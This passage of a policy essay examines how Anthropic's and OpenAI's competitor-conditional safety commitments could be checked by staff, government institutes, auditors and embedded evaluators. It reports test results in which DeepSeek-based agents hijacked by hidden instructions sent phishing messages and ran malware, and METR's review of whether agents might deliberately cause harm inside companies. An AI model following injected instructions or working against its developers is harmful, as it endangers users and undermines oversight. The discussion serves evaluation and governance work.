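Amodei replies to Calvin that Anthropic has often chosen safety at a high cost to its business. Besides the biology filters, he lists holding back Mythos, supporting California's safety law when regulation was unpopular, and refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. thezvi agrees that these steps were costly and does not think they were "nefarious schemes", though he suspects other considerations forced the decision in several cases. He still thinks a company can be the best available and yet "insufficient to meet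 the moment".

The critics' best argument applies even to developers who aren't greedy. Amodei writes that Anthropic can raise the whole industry's standards much more effectively if it is "at the frontier". Someone who sincerely believes this has a moral reason, as well as a commercial one, to find that rivals are close behind and careless. That person might resist a purely selfish conclusion but accept one that seems to serve the public. A record of sacrifices would not remove this bias, because the people who made them hold the same belief.

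Anthropic's biology filters are weak evidence that it wouldn't use its rivals' conduct as an excuse. It could have argued that the filters prevented little because terrorists would turn to more permissive models, but it kept them. But it has promised to maintain those protections whatever competitors do, so keeping them doesn't show how it would decide when a promise does depend on competitors.

### How strong the checks are

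OpenAI would have to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, but it would not have to name the rival or publish its evidence. Section 4.3 does require it to share information, but only to support the claim that its safeguards are still more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI doesn't promise to share its proof that the trigger was met, or its reasons for thinking that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase. It also doesn't specify who would receive the information, so it could share it only with a government office.

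Employees can check some of the reasoning. OpenAI's staff may ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. Anthropic gives the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the complete report.

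Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board gets a summary every quarter. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. But staff will often know no more about a rival than the executives do, and many presumably own shares in the company. Anthropic doesn't allow its official outside reviewers to have any such financial interest.

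Anthropic must get an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The executives, the board or the Trust decide whether it omits that much. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand a review in other cases. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not demand one for the August report, and thinks it should ask for one next time.

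When a review does take place, Anthropic must send the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The criticism may therefore arrive after the decision. Reviewers can also show that Anthropic reasoned badly about a competitor without having better evidence themselves. OpenAI's section 4.3 requires no outside review at all. (Government institutes and auditors might be more neutral judges of a rival.)

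### The competitive landscape analysis

When Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high but justifies proceeding partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk, it must compare its models and protections with those of relevant competitors in its Risk Report. This comparison, which Anthropic calls a competitive landscape analysis, covers current and future models. Anthropic must also explain in the report what benefits it expects from proceeding and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

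The threshold for requiring this analysis is lower than the one for requiring extra approval. If marginal risk plays a part in the decision but not a major one, Anthropic must publish the analysis, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the report without further approval.

The analysis could make a judgement that suits Anthropic much easier to challenge. If Anthropic claimed that a rival's filters were weak, the rival could respond with its own test results. However, Anthropic may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger the public. It would probably redact any comparison of future models first, because that would reveal its own plans.

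Neither of the two Risk Reports published by the end of November 2026 appears to have needed such an analysis. According to ai.rud.is, two of the four risk ratings in the August report worsened, but neither rose above "low". thezvi praises that report for discussing both absolute and marginal risk, so Anthropic did consider how other developers' systems affect its own contribution to risk, which is different from using rivals to justify proceeding when the industry's risk is high. The next report is due by mid-February 2027.

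### Whether OpenAI has used its clause

OpenAI is not known to have announced any adjustment under section 4.3 between April 2025, when it published the clause, and the end of November 2026. The changes it announced in 2026 mostly tightened safeguards. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra, and Free Press Journal reported that it was applying tougher ones as it scaled up the later stages of training.

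OpenAI may have had at least one opportunity to relax its safeguards. In July, Timm and colleagues found that xAI's Grok 4.5 was far easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's flagship model. OpenAI would still have had to confirm that Grok 4.5 met its High threshold and that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It may have concluded that it couldn't confirm both, or it may never have tried.

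This record is some evidence that OpenAI won't use every available excuse. But it can't show how OpenAI would judge a case if the clause would save it a lot of money. And if rivals' weak safeguards have already influenced its ordinary release decisions under section 4.2, the lack of announcements under section 4.3 would not reveal that.

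## Government institutes and auditors as neutral judges

A body with access to both developers' systems could settle many facts that a competitor can only guess at from outside, and it would have less to gain from the answer. To act as a neutral judge, it would need:

- access to both systems, including versions without filters and records of internal controls
- the skill to draw out what a model can do and to attack its safeguards
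- independence from both companies and from anyone who wants one of them to win
- permission to tell one company something about the other.

Several bodies now have expert staff and good access to AI systems. Far fewer are allowed to share their findings, because developers usually give access only to testers who promise confidentiality.

### The British and American institutes

The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. Its job is to test advanced AI systems, research safety, and exchange information with companies and other governments. AISI isn't a regulator, so it cannot demand access to a model or stop its release. It relies on developers' cooperation, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test their models.

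Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none.

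Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the center since 2024 and renegotiated their agreements. With Google, Microsoft, and xAI, that made five developers with agreements, but Meta was not among them.

The agreement with xAI may be the most useful one for OpenAI's clause, because CAISI may be able to test xAI's closed flagship model with its filters off. CAISI could therefore learn whether the model crosses a dangerous threshold before OpenAI knows. However, NIST's announcement doesn't provide for sharing the results with OpenAI. It describes the agreements as a way to share information, encourage voluntary improvements, and inform the government about AI capabilities and international competition.

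CAISI is also exposed to politics. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his post as director after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after a dispute over autonomous weapons. Anthropic could reasonably doubt that a body under the same administration would judge it fairly against a competitor.

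In June 2026, President Trump ordered a separate voluntary review. Developers can give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems, but the agencies have no authority to approve or block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The administration completed the testing framework by early August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026) but had still not published the text in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Until the text is published, a competitor told that a model did well under the framework can't tell what that result means.

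### What the EU can demand

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the documents it has requested don't show whether the provider is complying. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

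The AI Office can ask for access to a model through its API or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models with systemic risk must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, so the AI Office can ask how well a company guards its weights, which AISI and CAISI can't compel a company to answer.

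These powers would still be awkward to use for a competitor-conditional clause. A company that builds products on a model can complain about the model's provider, but being a rival developer does not by itself give a company that right. The AI Office would apply the Act's standards, which differ from OpenAI's High threshold, and would have to keep trade secrets confidential. The Act mainly covers models on the European market, so it probably would not cover a system that a company used only in its own American laboratories.

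The AI Office may also miss things that developers don't report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems and has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Medicare break-in. LawAI attributes this partly to uncertainty about which incidents the reporting duty covers.

| Requirement | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
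|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Voluntary | Voluntary, often without safeguards | Can demand access to models on the EU market |
| Competence | Tests frontier models, including in simulated cyberattacks | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Can use outside experts |
| Independence | Part of the British government | Part of a department that promotes American industry | Part of the EU's executive |
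| Telling a rival | No published arrangement | No published arrangement | Must protect trade secrets |

### What the institutes have compared

In May 2026, AISI published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack on a computer network. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI ran both models on the same task, a comparison that a competitor with a customer account could hardly produce.

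Both models could carry out the whole attack, but the result is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better at it. If the models were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs, one model would lead by at least three 37% of the time. Which model is better matters less for OpenAI's trigger than whether each crosses the threshold, and AISI's test doesn't apply OpenAI's definition of High or Critical. The test also doesn't measure how well either company's safeguards would have stopped a customer from launching the attack.

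CAISI has compared Chinese models with American ones several times. Its first report on DeepSeek, from September 2025, covered capability and safeguards. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* describes a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

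The gap in safeguards was much wider than sampling error could explain. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests in the jailbreak tests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Agents using DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow the malicious instructions, and in simulations they sent phishing messages and ran malware.

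These figures are more relevant to ordinary users than to OpenAI's clause, because a hijacked agent mainly harms the person using it, and refusals offer little protection in open-weight models such as DeepSeek's and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

In 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek had presented it as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI's private tests placed it closer to GPT-5, especially in cybersecurity, software development and abstract reasoning. It nearly matched the best models in mathematics. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputes CAISI's claim that the gap is widening, because Artificial Analysis's independent index shows a fairly constant gap. It also suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda.

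A model eight months behind could still meet OpenAI's trigger. As a precaution, OpenAI had treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry. If V4 Pro matched it in those fields, anyone could download a model that OpenAI would have treated as High. CAISI's comparison covered the natural sciences but doesn't settle whether V4 Pro meets the trigger, since a model can do well in general science without helping a novice build a weapon. A developer considering its clause would need the institute to run the biology tests and apply OpenAI's definition, instead of measuring the lag in months.

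AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 had an overall cyber score of 32.2%, while leading American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%. The American models' scores may have varied widely. If there were four models and three scored 85%, the fourth would have scored only about 50%. OpenAI could not tell from the published figures how far Kimi K3 was behind any particular competitor, or whether one of the unnamed models was OpenAI's own.

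| Test | Does it show dangerous capability? | Does it compare safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, network attack | Yes in cyber, but without applying OpenAI's threshold | No |
| DeepSeek, September 2025 | Only through general and field-specific benchmarks | Yes, against jailbreaks and hijacking |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Only as a lag behind American models | Not in the published comparison |
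| Kimi K3, joint test | Partly, as a cyber score | Not in the published comparison |

All these tests show that the systems exist, but nobody disputed that. None of them covers the security of a closed model's weights or the monitoring inside a company. The most relevant finding for the baseline risk is that use of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. But that figure counts ordinary users, and OpenAI would need to know how many attackers could use the system and what they could already get elsewhere.

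### Objections to an official judge

A careless developer has a reason to refuse voluntary tests. This is less of a problem than it was, because xAI has signed an agreement with CAISI and the institutes can download open-weight models without permission. But the institutes still need consent to test closed models, and even a developer that cooperates can decide what to share about its internal controls. Amodei wants to make such tests compulsory, and compares frontier models to airplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration must approve. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), his November proposals include independent tests and government authority to block models found unsafe.

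Secrecy is a problem even when developers cooperate. CAISI has published only a fraction of its evaluations in any detail, so a competitor usually can't check the method or learn the result. Some secrecy is necessary because full results could show attackers what a model can do for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that claims about AI should be accepted on verifiable evidence rather than "institutional faith". An institute could publish its methods, withhold the dangerous answers, and let a second institute repeat the tests.

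The suspicion that an institute will favour its own country's companies is strongest for CAISI. In its DeepSeek report, CAISI called Chinese models "adversary AI" (South China Morning Post, *Tech war*, 2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, called reliance on DeepSeek "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, 2025). Such statements give CAISI an incentive to find Chinese models weak in every way. That bias would affect OpenAI's clause in opposite ways, because finding a Chinese model incapable would keep the trigger from being met, while finding that it lacked safeguards would help to meet it.

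Outsiders can repeat the tests on open-weight models, which limits how far a biased institute could skew the results. Britain's part in the Kimi K3 test is a further check on bias, though a Chinese developer would hardly regard an American ally as neutral. AISI has fewer national champions to protect, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and in 2025 the British government signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their technology in public services.

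Better tests may also fail to change minds. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian notes that evaluations consistently showed Chinese models behind American ones over the previous year, yet many people in Washington still described China as catching up or possibly winning. Nobody she asked could say how large a lead would be enough. Similarly, an institute could measure Anthropic's lead perfectly without knowing whether Anthropic would call it "significant".

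#### Speed

Institutes need time for good tests, while developers release new versions every few weeks or months. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release. It recommends testing for jailbreaks and hijacking. Its report cites a virology test on which DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6%, against a human average of 22.6%. The Chinese site Huxiu (2026), in *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全*, carries a translation with a note in which the editor calls the report a product of confrontational thinking and urges readers to be critical.

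Three days of testing may be enough to show that a model gives dangerous answers, but probably not that it can't. The result also depends on which version is tested. After testing an early version of GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, wrote that judging the launched model reliably would require experiments on the final version, including further training done by the Center itself. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes that warning.

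Slow testing would do little harm under OpenAI's clause, since OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it has confirmed the facts. It would matter more in Anthropic's lead scenario. If an institute took three months to establish that Anthropic had a six-month lead, Anthropic could have used up half the lead before it had any duty to delay.

#### Reading a finding as permission

An official finding that a rival had poor safeguards could look like government permission for OpenAI to weaken its own. An institute meant to reduce risk might therefore refuse to issue one. It could limit the danger by certifying only the facts about the rival and stating that it had not judged whether relaxing safeguards would be safe. OpenAI would still have to show that the overall risk wouldn't meaningfully increase. But a company announcing a popular, less restricted product might mention the official finding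 more prominently than the caveat.

The institute could also send its finding to the rival first and give the rival time to fix the problem. In other cases, findings could raise standards. An institute that had tested two companies' safeguards would be well placed to provide the strong evidence that Anthropic's general upleveling scenario requires.

### Private evaluators

Private organisations have already compared some developers using non-public access. For METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review unpublished evidence. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's account, says that METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which of their unpublished evidence METR could include in its public report, but had no editorial control over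 the report itself.

This is close to what a neutral judge would do, since one team applied the same questions to four competitors. But METR examined only whether AI agents might intentionally cause harm inside the companies, not jailbreaks by customers or theft of the weights by outsiders. And xAI did not take part.

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what evidence a private evaluator can get. In 2025, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. For the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied on unpublished tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* marks where such evidence influenced its conclusions, so a competitor can see which findings it would have to take on trust.

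METR accepts no payment from companies for this work, although METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access to their models and free use of them. Tom's Hardware France's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists AISI among METR's donors, so if METR and AISI reached the same conclusion, that wouldn't be entirely independent confirmation. METR also depends on companies for future access, which a harsh finding might jeopardize.

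Anyone who holds several competitors' secrets also becomes a target for attackers. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Rivals can also test each other by agreement. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, but saw worrying behaviour from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did less well against jailbreaks aimed at their trained refusals. Both companies had released newer models by the time they published the results.

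Such an exchange gives a rival far better access than a customer account does. But each company could choose the tests that suited it, and either could refuse to repeat the exercise once the other might use the results to justify relaxing its own safeguards.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei originally proposed that such evaluators could check whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow, including how it trains models. Tests from outside can't provide this evidence. An embedded team could see whether monitoring was running, how many staff could reach the weights, and whether the company had used an unannounced version of its model.

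On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They normally cannot see customer data, privileged legal communications or the models' architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. First-tier evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval. METR is in the third tier, which adds employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the upper two tiers, but evaluators may publicly object to them.

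thezvi considers this less than the employee-like access Anthropic had promised. In his response to Amodei's second essay, he attributes the shortfall to intellectual property, which even a well-meaning company wants to hide.

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, where it is one of the four organisations in the November pilot. In principle, it has better access to the two companies than anyone else, but the arrangement keeps it from combining what it knows. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's embedded team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters article in The Indian Express, reports that negotiators had discussed barring an evaluator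 embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

These rules reasonably protect trade secrets, but they prevent an evaluator from comparing the companies. A single team could compare them only if both companies agreed in advance to the same question and the same permitted form of answer.

Control over publication was the main dispute in those negotiations. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish. It keeps the right to approve reports from new evaluators at first. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek approval over full reports.

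A company can greatly influence a report without changing its conclusions. According to РБК-Україна, OpenAI altered the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face breach and removed unpublished data, although the researchers said their main findings had not changed. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter demanding full independence, broad access and protection from retaliation.

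### Auditors in the accord and in state law

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 provides for external auditors for the companies that signed it, but РБК-Україна notes that the accord doesn't explain how the independent checks should work. Two auditors could use different tests and standards, so their reports wouldn't necessarily show which company was safer. If auditors reported only whether a company had followed its own policy, a company that fully followed a weak policy could get a better report than one that sometimes broke a strong policy.

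State legislation raises the same problem. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass Illinois's SB 315 in early 2026. The law's audits of frontier developers could produce more reliable evidence about one company's safeguards, but someone would still have to compare the results with OpenAI's own commitments to apply its clause.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers' safety. A company could then show an independent certificate without giving competitors the evidence behind it. But if developers choose and pay their certifiers, the most lenient certifiers may attract the most clients. AB 1405, also introduced in 2025, would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. The register might help expose bad auditors, but it wouldn't give auditors access to a competitor.

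Anthropic's own reviewers show how hard it is to avoid ties with the industry. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers of Risk Reports to have expertise, no financial interest in the company and reasons to be candid. They must not depend entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies. NDTV reports that Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, is working with Anthropic as an evaluator. Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware France. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but OpenAI would have good reason to object if Faculty judged a dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic.

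As a partial remedy, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes a law requiring frontier developers to engage outside evaluators. It also suggests rating evaluators and assigning them to developers so that companies can't choose the most lenient one, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains. thezvi supports audits but doubts that they have "teeth". An auditor that can't impose consequences could still establish facts relevant to a competitor's clause, provided the rival gave it access.

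### Certifying a comparison without revealing secrets

Some existing proposals come close to creating a body that could certify a comparison. Anthropic suggests that third parties should eventually govern all relevant frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Until governments provide this oversight, standards organisations or auditors could do so by agreement. Such a body could publish only its verdict on each company, which would answer almost exactly the question in Anthropic's scenario of careful rivals.

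*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI has been working since March with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If neither side had to reveal its material, a tester could run secret questions on a secret model. OpenAI could then run its biology test, which is based on unpublished results, on a rival's model without giving the rival those results.

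In *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), Andrew Yao showed how two millionaires could find out who was richer without revealing their wealth to each other or to anyone else. Two developers could compare safeguard scores in the same way, but either could enter a false score, so a judge would still need to check that the scores are true.

#### What one answer gives away

Even if the judge may tell OpenAI only whether the facts about a rival are "confirmed" or "not confirmed", the answer can reveal a lot. Suppose outsiders think there is a 30% chance that the rival has an unreleased Critical cyber system, and a 50% chance that such a system would lack comparable safeguards. They would then see a 15% chance that the trigger is met.

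- "Confirmed" raises the probability that the system exists from 30% to 100%, and also reveals that its protection is weak.
- "Not confirmed" lowers the probability that it exists to about 18%, since it could still exist with good safeguards.

A released model's existence is already public, so the answer reveals less. The judge should also use "not confirmed" when the evidence is inconclusive. If it had a separate answer for inconclusive evidence, OpenAI could learn whether the rival had refused access. The distinction is unnecessary for OpenAI's clause, because the company keeps its safeguards in place either way.

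Answering repeated questions reveals much more than answering one. Suppose safeguards had whole-number scores from 0 to 100, and OpenAI could ask whether the rival's score was below any number it chose. Seven answers would be enough to find the exact score, since each answer can halve the remaining range. To prevent this, the judge would have to fix the standard in advance and answer only one question about each version of the rival's model.

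OpenAI's promise to stay more protective makes this harder, because the comparison has to continue for as long as OpenAI's safeguards are relaxed. If OpenAI kept its safeguards at one level, each new check would reveal only whether the rival had risen above that level. But if OpenAI could keep lowering them and asking for another check, it would gradually learn the rival's score.

Publishing the finding could also help attackers. OpenAI has to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, and if only five companies have a system at that level and four have shown strong safeguards, attackers can guess that the finding concerns the fifth. The judge could delay its answer until the rival has had time to fix its safeguards, though that wouldn't help with an open-weight model.

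Short answers can also be wrong. Suppose a fifth of the rivals that the judge examines lack comparable safeguards. If it recognises 95% of those and wrongly accuses 5% of the others, about 83% of its findings against rivals will be right. That may be too low for a step as risky as relaxing safeguards, so the judge should publish its expected error rates even if it keeps the test results secret.

Rivals would also have different reasons to cooperate with the two companies' clauses. A careless competitor gains nothing from helping OpenAI confirm its weaknesses. But a competitor far behind Anthropic might gain from letting a judge certify that it will not soon have a highly capable model, because Anthropic would then have a duty to delay and the competitor could catch up. It would weigh that benefit against the embarrassment of showing investors how far behind it was. It might also try to look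 slower than it was, so the judge would need to check its actual research records.
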